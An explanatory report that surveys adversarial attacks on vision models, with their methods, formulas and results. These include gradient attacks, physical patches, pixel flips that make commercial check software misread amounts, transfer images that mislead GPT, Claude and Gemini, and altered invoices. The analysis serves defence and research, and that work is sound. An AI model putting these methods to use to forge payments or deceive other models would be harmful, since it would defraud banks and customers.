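# Adversarial attacks on machine vision in payments, medical imaging and robotics

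## What is an adversarial input, and where does it matter?

An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is designed to make a machine-learning model err, often through a change that a person would not notice or would think harmless. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) describes a check for $401 that a person reads correctly but commercial software reads as $701. The researchers made it by switching pixels in the check's image between black and white, and tested it on software they had licensed, not at a working bank. Similar inputs can mislead the models that match faces to accounts, flag disease in medical scans and guide robots.

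### From pixels to an answer

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A grayscale picture has one number per pixel, for its brightness, and a colour picture has three. An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score for each possible answer, so a classifier for handwritten digits returns ten scores. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which compute the scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple operation such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the results to the next layer.

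A last step turns the raw scores into confidences that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The usual formula raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so an answer that scores 5 points higher than another gets about 150 times the confidence. The answer with the highest confidence becomes the output.

During training, an algorithm goes through a large collection of labelled images and adjusts the weights a little at a time to raise the confidence in the right labels. This favours right answers on images like those in the collection, but it doesn't require the function to behave sensibly on images that someone has constructed to be different. The same arithmetic produces both the answer and the confidence, so a wrong answer can have very high confidence.

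### Ordinary errors, noise and deliberate changes

Every classifier makes ordinary errors. A digit reader with 98% accuracy misreads two digits in a hundred, and the mistakes fall where the handwriting is hard to read. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) excludes such errors from its classification of attacks because they arise without an adversary.

Unusual inputs also cause errors without any tampering. Examples include a scan from a type of machine not represented in the training images, a check in rare handwriting, and a road sign half covered in snow. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, describe adversarial examples as small, intentional shifts away from the training data. The intention matters in practice. A hospital can estimate how often a new scanner will cause errors by testing the model on a sample of its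 scans, but that error rate is a poor guide to what an attacker can do, because the attacker searches for an image that the model gets wrong and then uses it.

Small changes computed to fool a network can do far more damage than random noise of about the same size. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", compared the two on small networks trained on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The networks misclassified about 2% of clean test digits, and between 2.2% and 2.6% after random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 was added. Changes of about the same size, computed for a particular network, raised that network's error to 100%. In another test, networks still correctly classified half of the digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them.

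The same group found tiny changes that made AlexNet, a leading photo classifier of the time, label pictures of quite different things as ostriches. They also found that some digits altered to fool one network fooled others too. This tendency, called transfer, lets an attacker develop an altered image on one model and use it against another. Digits altered for one network caused 26.2% error on a network with different layer sizes and 5.9% on one trained on a separate set of images. When the researchers enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, those rates rose to 98% and 43%.

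NIST traces early work on deliberate attacks against learning systems to 1988, and in 2004 researchers were already defeating spam filters by changing the text of e-mails. NIST also credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding a similar way to compute adversarial examples in 2013. The image results surprised researchers because the images had to change so little.

Early explanations attributed adversarial inputs to the extreme complexity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that a much simpler property was enough: many tiny changes add up if they all push the score in the same direction. For example, a model might compute the score for an answer by multiplying each number in an image by a weight and adding the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If every weight has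 size 0.01, some positive and some negative, an attacker can move each number by 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. This raises the score by 150,528 × 1/255 × 0.01, or about 5.9. If the other scores stay the same, the odds in favour of that answer are multiplied by more than 350.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. In this example they typically shift the score by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less, and the gap widens as images get larger.

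Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. They also used the idea to develop a fast, one-step method for computing adversarial examples for deep networks. The linear test shows that even a simple model can have this weakness, but it does not show how much of the weakness in deep networks has the same cause.

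### Changes that people can see

In the 2013 work, an adversarial example was an image *x* plus the smallest change *r* that makes a classifier *f* assign it a given wrong label *l*, so that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel still in its valid range. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, point out that this definition leaves out attacks that don't try to keep the change small. For instance, an adversarial patch is a visible, confined pattern that causes errors when it appears in view of a camera. An attacker may also replace the original image.

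Their wider definition covers any image that people would accept as a normal instance of one thing while the model outputs another. The change can be obvious as long as it looks harmless, like a sticker on a road sign or a pair of glasses with a patterned frame. This definition suits cameras in public places better, since an attacker there can often put an object in view but cannot edit the image file.

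### Describing the attacker

To judge a report that an attack "worked", a reader needs to know what the attacker wanted, knew and could change. Security researchers call these assumptions a threat model.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. In face recognition, these are called dodging (not being recognised as oneself) and impersonation (being accepted as a chosen other person). An attack's published success rate is the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wanted, so it depends on which kind of attack was tested. A forger gains nothing if the bank's software reads $401 as $101, but an untargeted test would count that as a success.

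A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its weights, while a black-box attack assumes none, although the attacker may be able to submit images and observe the output. Some systems return confidence scores, which show whether a small change helped, while others return only the final answer. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who cannot query the system has to develop the attack on another model and rely on it transferring to the target. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, and white-box tests as a way to learn how a system would perform in the worst case. The designer of an adaptive attack also knows the defence it must defeat.

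Access is where the attacker can intervene. An attacker who can reach stored images can change any pixel in the file. Otherwise, the attacker can place a patterned object in front of the camera, but the pattern has to still work when the distance, angle and lighting change. When the target is a biometric system, researchers call this a presentation attack, a term that covers masks and printed photos as well as patterned glasses.

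The attacker can also bypass the camera by replacing its feed with prepared images or video. NIST's glossary includes this under *injection attack*, giving examples such as a forged video of a user or a false image of an identity document. Injection gives a remote attacker much of the control that comes with editing a file. Balkanski and colleagues note that a forger doesn't need to print an altered check, because redirecting a phone's camera input to an image file is easy on Android.

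The perturbation budget is the largest change that the attacker may make. Serban and colleagues describe three common ways to measure it. Suppose an attacker brightens one pixel by 0.1, darkens another by 0.2 and leaves the rest alone:

- The L0 measure counts the altered pixels and gives 2.
- The L2 measure is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images and gives about 0.22.
- The L∞ measure takes the largest change to any single pixel and gives 0.2. The limit on this measure is usually written epsilon.

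None of these numbers measures how visible a change is. In a black-and-white image, a pixel can only flip from one color to the other, and a single black dot on white paper stands out more than several flipped pixels along the edge of a pen stroke. Balkanski and colleagues therefore changed only pixels along these edges, even though this meant altering more of them.

This report covers evasion attacks, which target a model that is already trained and running. It does not cover poisoning, in which someone with access to the model's development tampers with the training data or the training process. A poisoned model may work normally until a hidden trigger appears in an image.

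### What the models decide

In payments, one kind of vision model reads the amount on a check that a customer has photographed. Check software of the type that Balkanski and colleagues tested uses separate models to read the amount in figures and in words, and flags the check if the two differ or the confidence is low. Another kind of vision model compares a face with a stored photo or an identity document and accepts the match if the similarity is above a threshold. A match can open an account, approve a payment or release a public benefit. NIST's guidance on identity checks lists biometric comparison and presentation attack detection as safeguards against the use of stolen identities. Presentation attack detection, also called a liveness check, tries to reject photos, masks and replays. *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood*, a May 2026 article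 in the trade publication Biometric Update, described liveness checks as widely adopted in response to AI-generated fake faces and videos. The losses fall on banks, on customers whose money or identity the attacker uses, and on public agencies. According to NIST, ID.me, a face recognition service that several US states used to screen unemployment claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People used masks, deepfakes and pictures of others, none of which requires the computed pixel changes described above.

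In medicine, a model may mark a suspicious area on a scan, estimate the chance of disease or move an urgent case up the queue. A clinician normally decides what to do next, so a wrong output causes harm only if the clinician also fails to catch it. A missed disease can delay treatment, and a false finding can lead to a needless procedure or an unwarranted insurance payment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 of them in September 2026, including 1,230 in radiology. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 792 of the 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025 were authorised in the preceding three years. They also warn that authorisation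 does not mean a device is in use, and their radiology category includes products such as software for planning radiation treatment. The list therefore shows what hospitals may buy, but is only a rough guide to how many scans a model reads. Mesko found no authorised device that uses generative AI or a large language model, so experiments on multimodal models, which are large general-purpose models that accept both images and text, concern a different kind of system from the devices on the list.

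In robotics, the model identifies and locates objects in front of the machine, and other software uses the result to plan a grasp, a path or a stop. Some newer robots combine these steps in a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. The robot can move within a fraction of a second, often without anyone checking the output first. A mistake can damage goods or the robot and injure people nearby, who may have had no part in the decision to use the machine. Cars with automated driving functions have the same problem at higher speed. NIST cites research demonstrations in which attacks made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Its prominent examples of attacks outside research settings involve face recognition, phishing page detection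 and malware detection.

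## How is an image made that a network misreads?

An attacker who may shift every number in an image slightly still has to choose a direction for each one. For a linear model, the weights settle the choice. If *x* is the list of inputs, *w* the list of weights and *r* the change, the new score is

*w* · (*x* + *r*) = *w* · *x* + *w* · *r*

The attack therefore adds *w* · *r*, whatever the picture shows. If each input can change by at most ε, the best attack changes every input by exactly ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. Goodfellow and colleagues give the resulting gain as ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of inputs.

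For the colour image in the previous section, which has 150,528 inputs, this product equals the gain of 5.9. If each input changes in a random direction instead, the typical change in the score grows only with the square root of *n*, which is about 388 here. This is why random changes moved that score by only 0.015.

The advantage of the aligned change is thus a factor of 388 here, and would be 55 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes the gain but not this factor. If a model's weights get smaller as its images get larger, its output is therefore harder to change than the example suggests.

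Goodfellow and colleagues also found that training a network on random noise gives it almost no protection. They trained networks to read digits in images with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. These networks misread 86.2% or 90.4% of images with computed changes of the same maximum size, depending on the type of noise used in training. A network trained without noise misread 89.4%.

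### Following the gradient

A deep network has no single list of weights connecting pixels to scores, but an attacker can compute a local equivalent. Training uses a loss, *J*, which rises as the network's confidence in the right label falls. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect *J*. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and does the same for each pixel. The result is the gradient, written ∇*J*, which has one number per input value. A single backward pass through the layers is enough to compute it.

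The fast gradient sign method, the one-step method that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only the signs of these numbers:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*J*(*x*, *y*))

Here *y* is the correct label. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces *y* with the wrong label they want the network to give and subtracts the second term instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that label.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and two pixels both have the value 0.50. If the gradient is 0.003 at the first and −2 at the second, the first becomes 0.51 and the second 0.49. Both change by the full 0.01 despite their different gradients, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and changing one by less would not allow a larger change to the other. As the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, a last step clips any value that has left the valid range.

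One step is often enough to cause an error. This method produced the 89.4% error rate above, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives an error rate of about 63–69% for brightness shifts of between 2 and 32 on a 255-point scale. Making the shift sixteen times larger added surprisingly little error. One likely reason is that the gradient describes the slope only at the starting image, so a long step can overshoot when the function is curved.

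Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead and computes a new gradient at each one. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write it as

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*J*(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

The step size is α. The projection, Π, moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε from its original value back to the limit. In their own tests, these researchers used 50 steps of size ε/4 and repeated the search five times. A pixel can reach its limit in four steps, and the remaining steps let it reverse direction if the gradient changes sign.

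Both methods set a limit on the size of the change and increase the network's error as much as possible within it. An earlier method, published by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, penalises larger changes instead of setting a limit. It searches for the change *r* that minimises *c*|*r*| + *J*(*x* + *r*, *y*ₜ), where *y*ₜ is the label the attacker wants and *c* sets the strength of the penalty.

### Attacking without the weights

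An attacker who cannot see the weights cannot compute the gradient, but can estimate it if the system returns scores. The attacker raises one pixel by a small amount *h* and notes the score *S*, then lowers the same pixel by *h* and notes the score again. The slope for pixel *i* is about

[*S*(*x* + *h* at pixel *i*) − *S*(*x* − *h* at pixel *i*)] / 2*h*

At two queries per input value, estimating a single gradient for a 224 by 224 colour image takes 301,056 queries. Methods that need fewer queries change a random group of pixels at once and keep the change if the score moves in the direction the attacker wants. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods of this kind, and others that need only the final label. With labels alone, an attacker can start from a picture that the model already gets wrong and move it gradually towards the original, keeping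 only the steps that preserve the wrong answer.

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs projected gradient descent on a substitute model and doesn't need to search on the target. The resulting images fool the target less often than images computed against it directly. In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a digit network misread 89.4% of the images computed against it, but only 40.9% of those computed against a second network that they had trained to resist attacks.

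An attack can work less well on the target than on the substitute because the altered image can depend on peculiarities of the substitute that the target doesn't share. To reduce this loss, attackers often optimise the change against several substitutes at once, and on randomly cropped and resized copies of the image. A change that works across all of these is more likely to work on a model the attacker has never seen.

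### Making an attack survive a camera

The methods so far assume that the network receives exactly the numbers the attacker computed, but a camera changes them. Early experiments with printed images had succeeded, but the photos were taken from close by and nearly straight on. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that such attacks would fail when viewed from a moving car because the distance and angle keep changing.

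Researchers altered photos of stop signs to fool YOLO, a detector that finds and labels the objects in a scene, and printed them on ordinary paper. From half a metre away, the detector found 65% of the clean signs but only 29% of those altered with a many-step method. From 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack made almost no difference. The team then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windshield. In one run, the detector labelled an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. A majority vote over successive frames would have identified the sign correctly.

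The evidence had gaps, some of which Lu and colleagues pointed out. Distance didn't always weaken the attack. When they altered signs with the one-step method against a separate traffic-sign classifier, the detector found 47% of them from half a metre and 7% from 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the clean signs. Their evidence on angles came from one small test, in which the detector mistook an altered sign for a toilet from one position about 20 centimetres away. The larger problem was that they had computed every attack for a single fixed view. The failure of these attacks from other views is weak evidence that an attack designed to work from all of them would fail too, and Lu and colleagues left open whether anyone could build such an attack.

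Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did so with a method called expectation over transformation. Instead of maximising the confidence in the wrong label for one image, it maximises the average over a range of views:

maximise over *x*′: average over *t* of [log *P*(*y*ₜ | *t*(*x*′)) − λ · *d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*))]

Each *t* is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or added camera noise. *P* is the confidence in the wanted label, *d* measures the visible difference in colour, and λ sets how much that difference counts. At every step, the program picks a batch of random transformations, computes the gradient through each and moves in the average direction. For a solid object, *x* is the colour pattern on its surface, and *t* renders the object as a camera would see it from a random position. The team also included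 random colour errors, because 3D printers reproduce colours poorly.

The group printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, then photographed each 100 times from different angles. A standard ImageNet classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photos, a turtle in 2 and something else in 16. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 photos and a baseball in 10. The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. In a larger simulated test with 200 combinations of object and target label, the target label appeared in 83.4% of views on average, though results varied widely between objects.

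This answered the question about angles, but under different conditions from the stop-sign test. The target was a classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, and the researchers had full access to it. Their simulated camera distance varied only between 2.5 and 3 units, while Lu and colleagues had tripled theirs. In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, who were members of the sceptical group, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that physical objects had fooled two standard detectors, although the changes had to be large.

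Athalye and colleagues found that making an attack robust to a wider range of views generally required a larger change to the object. Their method gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen range.

An attacker who uses an adversarial patch doesn't try to hide the change to the image. Athalye and colleagues report that Brown and colleagues used expectation over transformation to produce a small patch that could be added to any scene. A program pastes the current pattern into many different pictures, at random positions, sizes and brightness levels, and adjusts it to raise the network's average confidence in the label the attacker wants. It can give the pixels inside the patch any printable colour but leaves the rest of each picture unchanged. Because the average covers different scenes as well, the attacker can print the pattern without knowing what else will be in the camera's view.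 Stickers on stop signs apply the same principle to one known object.

### Why do such images exist?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples are so common because networks are close to linear around any given image, so many small changes add up, as in the example above. The success of the one-step method supports this, as does the vulnerability of linear models to adversarial examples.

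*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account. Networks built from simple operations, such as replacing negative values with zero, consist of many linear pieces joined at bends. If the linear account were exact, an image and its altered version would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more bends than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the account, but a looser version could still hold, since a network's output can change almost steadily along a path with many slight bends. Even then, linearity can explain why separately trained networks share the same weaknesses only if the networks have also learned similar things.

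In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the common cause in the training data. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A useful but non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but a small change can make it indicate the wrong class. Training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label, so a faint texture that no person notices can affect the network's output as much as ears or a tail.

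Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. They altered each training photo slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. A photo that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled photos and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right when they had chosen the new classes at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training.

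The random version can contain a little visible information, because the alteration may make a dog look very slightly like a cat. A second version avoided this by giving all photos of a given class the same wrong label, so anything a person could see in the photos pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right, so the tiny alterations carried real information about the classes.

The theory also accounts for transfer, since networks trained on similar data tend to pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled photos. The types that learned most from these photos were also fooled most often by images altered to fool the original network.

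Some adversarial examples don't fit the non-robust features theory. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed some that neither transfer to other networks nor teach a new network anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", or blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, not just the labels of one task. The theory also doesn't explain how a network stores these features, so it cannot predict which pixels an attack will change.

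Stevinson and colleagues propose a mechanism for that. Networks often represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Three concepts can share two dimensions with their directions 120 degrees apart, but then activating one by 1 lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. Ordinary images activate few concepts at a time, so this interference stays small. An attacker can make the interference add up by slightly activating many concepts in a combination that no natural image produces.

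In small artificial networks, the team could calculate the best attack from these overlaps, and projected gradient descent found nearly the same one. The two attacks had a similarity of 0.92 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes scored about 0. Transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' internal arrangements became more alike. Image classifiers also showed the predicted pattern, but the main tests used networks with a bottleneck that the researchers had added to force concepts together.

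*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) goes further and treats superposition as possibly the main cause, while conceding that the field has no widely accepted explanation. Superposition can't be the only cause, because Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error of a linear model that tells 3s from 7s to 99%, and that model has only one distinction to represent, so it doesn't need superposition. Stevinson and colleagues therefore describe superposition as sufficient for the weakness but not necessary, and as a complement to the explanations based on data.

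### Do transferred images still fool leading models?

If separately trained networks share weaknesses, images computed on small public models might fool large commercial ones. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested this on multimodal models, and in both, most of the images fooled the models.

Nie and colleagues used three versions of CLIP as substitutes. CLIP is a family of public models that turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers that are similar when the picture and caption match. The attack alters a source picture until its numbers resemble those of an unrelated target picture. Earlier attacks compared only the output of CLIP's last layer, while this one compares several late layers and randomly switches off parts of the substitutes, so that the result depends less on any one of them. Making an image took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card and required no queries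 to the commercial models.

The researchers then asked each commercial model to describe the altered picture and the target picture, and had a language model rate how similar the two descriptions were. They counted a rating above 0.5 as a success. When each pixel could change by at most 16/255, the attack succeeded 77.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1, and averaged 77.1% over ten commercial models. An older method, M-Attack, averaged 36.2% with the same substitutes. On six of the models, the new attack's average fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255.

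In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) cover different regions of a picture, check how a public multimodal model's answers change, and concentrate their alterations where the answers change most. Without any queries to the target model, the attack succeeded on 93% of 100 image pairs with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 121 queries per image to the target, the rates rose to 97%, 85% and 70%.

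However, their threshold for success was lower, at a similarity of 0.3. On a stricter test, which required the description to contain all three keywords for the target picture, the success rates were between 10% and 22%. In most cases, the model picked up only part of the false scene. That may be enough to mislead someone who relies on the description, but forging an exact number on a check requires more control.

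The two studies also differ on which models are easier to fool. For M-Attack, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured success rates of 96% on GPT-5 and 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Nie and colleagues measured 29.1% on GPT-5.4 and 42.8% on Claude 4.6. The studies used different substitutes, images, model versions and thresholds, so neither reliably ranks the companies' models.

Newer models are sometimes harder to attack. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested small commercial models with an established attack that alters a picture and its caption together. The attack succeeded on about 69% of pairs with the two small GPT-4.1 models, but on 33% with GPT-5 Nano and 47% with GPT-5 Mini. Longer reasoning does not reliably protect a model. When Nie and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to high, their attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70%, and in one example the model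 resisted the attack only when it answered without reasoning.

Nie and colleagues optimised their changes for image files, as did Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, and neither group allowed for printing, viewing angle or lighting. Their success rates therefore apply to an attacker who can upload a file or replace a camera's feed. The same images would probably succeed less often if they were printed and placed in front of a camera.

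## Can a bank's check reader be made to read the wrong amount?

Before reading an amount, mobile deposit software turns the customer's photo into pure black and white, a step called binarisation that many text-reading programs share. It then cuts out the amount in figures (the courtesy amount) and the amount in words (the legal amount) and passes each to its own model. Each model returns a short list of likely amounts, with a confidence score for each.

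The software uses one model to read the amount in digits and another to read it in words, and it flags the check if the readings differ or either is uncertain. To turn a $100 check into a $900 one, an attacker therefore has to make the first model read "900" and the second read "nine hundred". Balkanski and colleagues produced matching errors of this kind on 19 of 111 checks in an attack on software whose makers supply major US banks.

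### Why black and white makes the attack harder

The methods in the previous section shift many pixels by small amounts, and binarisation removes most of these shifts. Suppose the software turns every pixel below 128 black and every other pixel white, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If an attacker darkens a pixel from 230 to 222, it still becomes white. Only pixels close to 128 can switch colour, and most of these are at the edges of pen strokes.

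The gradient is a poor guide for an attacker who edits the black-and-white image directly, because it measures the effect of a tiny change and flipping a pixel is the largest change possible. Trying every combination isn't feasible either, because there are about 35 quadrillion ways to choose seven pixels from a 28 by 28 image of a digit.

Balkanski and colleagues flipped one pixel at a time. In the simplest version of their attack, a program tries flipping each pixel, keeps the flip that most reduces the model's confidence in the right answer, and repeats the search on the new image. The attack needs the model's confidence scores but not its weights. Seven flips in a digit image would take about 5,500 queries.

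The full version tests only pixels along the edges of strokes, where changes are less noticeable. It saves queries by starting with the neighbours of the last pixel it flipped, because influential pixels tend to lie close together. The researchers limited flips to a fifth of the average number of ink pixels per character.

The simplest version of the attack succeeded on 80% of images against a network trained on handwritten digits, flipping at most 7 of the 784 pixels in each image. The full version needed slightly more flips but far fewer queries to the network. The team found similar results on a model they trained to read amounts from real Uruguayan bank checks.

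They also proved that no attack of this kind can fool every possible classifier by flipping only a few pixels. With ten classes and 784 pixels, there is a classifier for which at least one image in each class keeps its label after any 165 flips. However, the classifier in the proof has random weights and would be useless for reading digits, so the proof is little reassurance about real check readers.

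### Changing printed words

Printed text can also be attacked, even though it is more regular than handwriting. Balkanski and colleagues tested attacks on Tesseract, a widely used open-source program for reading text, with 100 black-and-white images of four-letter English words. They counted an attack as successful only if Tesseract read a different English word. Flipping a single pixel was enough for about half of the images.

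The attacker has to flip the right pixel. When the researchers tested every pixel in an image of the word "idle", most flips made Tesseract more confident in the correct reading.

Two years earlier, Song and Shmatikov had attacked Tesseract with small changes in shades of grey (*Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, 2018). They had full knowledge of the model and used its gradient. They chose 120 pairs of words with opposite meanings and similar spellings, such as "hire" and "fire", and printed them in 16 font styles. In most styles, Tesseract read more than 90% of the altered words as their opposites. The lowest rate was 79%, in regular Courier.

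The same method worked on whole documents. In one e-mail, Song and Shmatikov changed the date, time and name that Tesseract read. In another, about US forces in Afghanistan, Tesseract read "increase" as "decrease". Errors like these are hard to catch by checking the output alone, because the text still reads like normal English.

An attacker can't copy an altered word into another document and expect Tesseract to misread it the same way, because Tesseract reads a whole line at a time and its reading of a word depends on the words around it. The altered images also failed to fool other text readers. One of these, OCRopus, converts its input to pure black and white, which removed almost all of the change.

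### The test on commercial check software

Balkanski and colleagues studied check software because of the scale of check fraud, which cost US banks $1.3 billion in 2018. They first had to find a wrong amount that both models might output. On an unaltered check, each model usually assigns almost no confidence to any amount but the true one, and the models' lists of possible amounts may have no wrong amount in common. The researchers therefore lowered both models' confidence in the true amount, looked for a wrong amount that now received some confidence from both, and pushed both models towards it. As a result, the attacker had only limited control over which wrong amount came out.

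Both models read the same wrong amount on 17.1% of the checks. In about three quarters of these cases, each model had at least 50% confidence in the wrong amount. Both read the $401 check in the example as $701, with at least 80% confidence.

For the high-confidence successes, the attack flipped on average about 12 pixels in the amount in figures and 15 in the amount in words. These changes were hard to see because the check images were about 1,000 pixels wide. The attack needed 1,615 queries on average for the figures and 8,757 for the words. One likely reason is that an amount in words is longer and has more edge pixels to test.

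The 17.1% includes every case in which the two models agreed on a wrong amount, whether higher or lower than the true one. A person depositing a check gains only if the amount read is higher, so the share of checks useful for fraud may be smaller. But each query took a lot of resources, and an attacker with the resources for a longer search might succeed more often.

The researchers also had their own copy of the software, which a bank customer would probably lack, and it returned confidence scores for every image. Someone who could see only whether the bank had accepted a deposit would learn much less from each attempt, and could not realistically submit the same check 10,000 times. A real attacker would need access to the software or a substitute model similar enough that changes that worked on it would also work on the bank's software.

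The test was entirely digital and ended once the software had read the amount, so the altered checks did not go through a bank's other fraud controls. The experiment shows that commercial amount readers had this weakness in 2020, but not how often a bank would have paid out the wrong sum.

### Does scanning undo the changes?

Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, concluded that adversarial examples were no real threat to systems that read text, because scanning a page would undo the changes. They printed and scanned one image to see what scanning does, then imitated the effects in software by shifting the image one pixel sideways, adding noise, blurring it slightly, and cropping and resizing it.

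The researchers simulated scanning 10,000 images of handwritten digits altered with the fast gradient sign method. Their network had misread all of them before the scan, but it read 80% correctly afterwards. When the researchers instead converted each pixel to black or white, the network read 99% correctly.

The experiment's design made the changes easy to undo. The attack had increased the change to each digit only until the network first misread it, so a small disturbance could restore the right answer. The changes were also in shades of grey, which binarisation tends to remove. Binarisation does not remove the changes made in the attack by Balkanski and colleagues, because the flipped pixels are already fully black or white.

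Printing and photographing a check could still blur those pixels away, a possibility Balkanski and colleagues did not test. In a 1,000-pixel-wide image of a six-inch check, each pixel covers about 0.15 millimetres, and both the printer and the camera would have to preserve marks that small.

Song and Shmatikov printed and scanned some of their altered words, after optimising the changes to survive rescaling. They show one successful example, which Tesseract read as "inferiority". The change was about five times larger than in their digital examples, and the word looked noisy. Changes large enough to survive scanning often made Tesseract reject the image as poor quality.

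Scanning can protect a bank only if the attacker has to go through a scanner or camera. Graese and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who can submit an image directly, such as someone changing the amount deposited into their own account. A forger who replaces a phone's camera input with an image file also submits an image directly.

### Invoices and other documents

In many newer systems, a single model takes a picture of an invoice and a question, such as what the total is, and generates an answer without a separate program to read the text. A business might connect such a model to software that makes payments. The sender of an invoice can write any amount on it, but an altered image could make the software pay a different amount from the one a human reviewer sees.

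In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) altered 1,000 invoices to make two small public models, Pix2Struct and Donut, give an answer the attacker had chosen. They had full knowledge of each model and of the question. Changes of up to 8/255 per pixel worked on nearly all documents with Pix2Struct. With Donut, changes of up to 32/255 worked on just under 80%. They also tried stronger changes confined to a small square in the corner of the page, roughly where a stamp or logo might go. These worked nearly every time on Pix2Struct but less than 20% of the time on Donut.

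The chosen answers were stock phrases such as "Unclear" and "No Answer". The researchers expect the method to work for false amounts too, but did not test this. Both models were also unreliable on unaltered invoices, scoring 51% and 41% on a measure of how closely their answers matched the correct ones.

Forcing several answers at once was harder, and on Donut the success rate fell almost to zero when the attacker tried to force two particular answers from the same document. This suggests that a payment system could get some protection by asking for related facts, such as the total and the individual charges, and comparing the answers, much as check software compares the amount in figures with the amount in words.

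An attacker can also hide the changes in an ordinary part of the page, such as a watermark. In *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, Han, Dang and colleagues (2026) covered documents with the word "confidential" in faint diagonal lettering and altered pixels only inside the letters, which took up about 8% of the page. They designed the changes to disrupt the model's internal representation of the page rather than to produce a particular answer.

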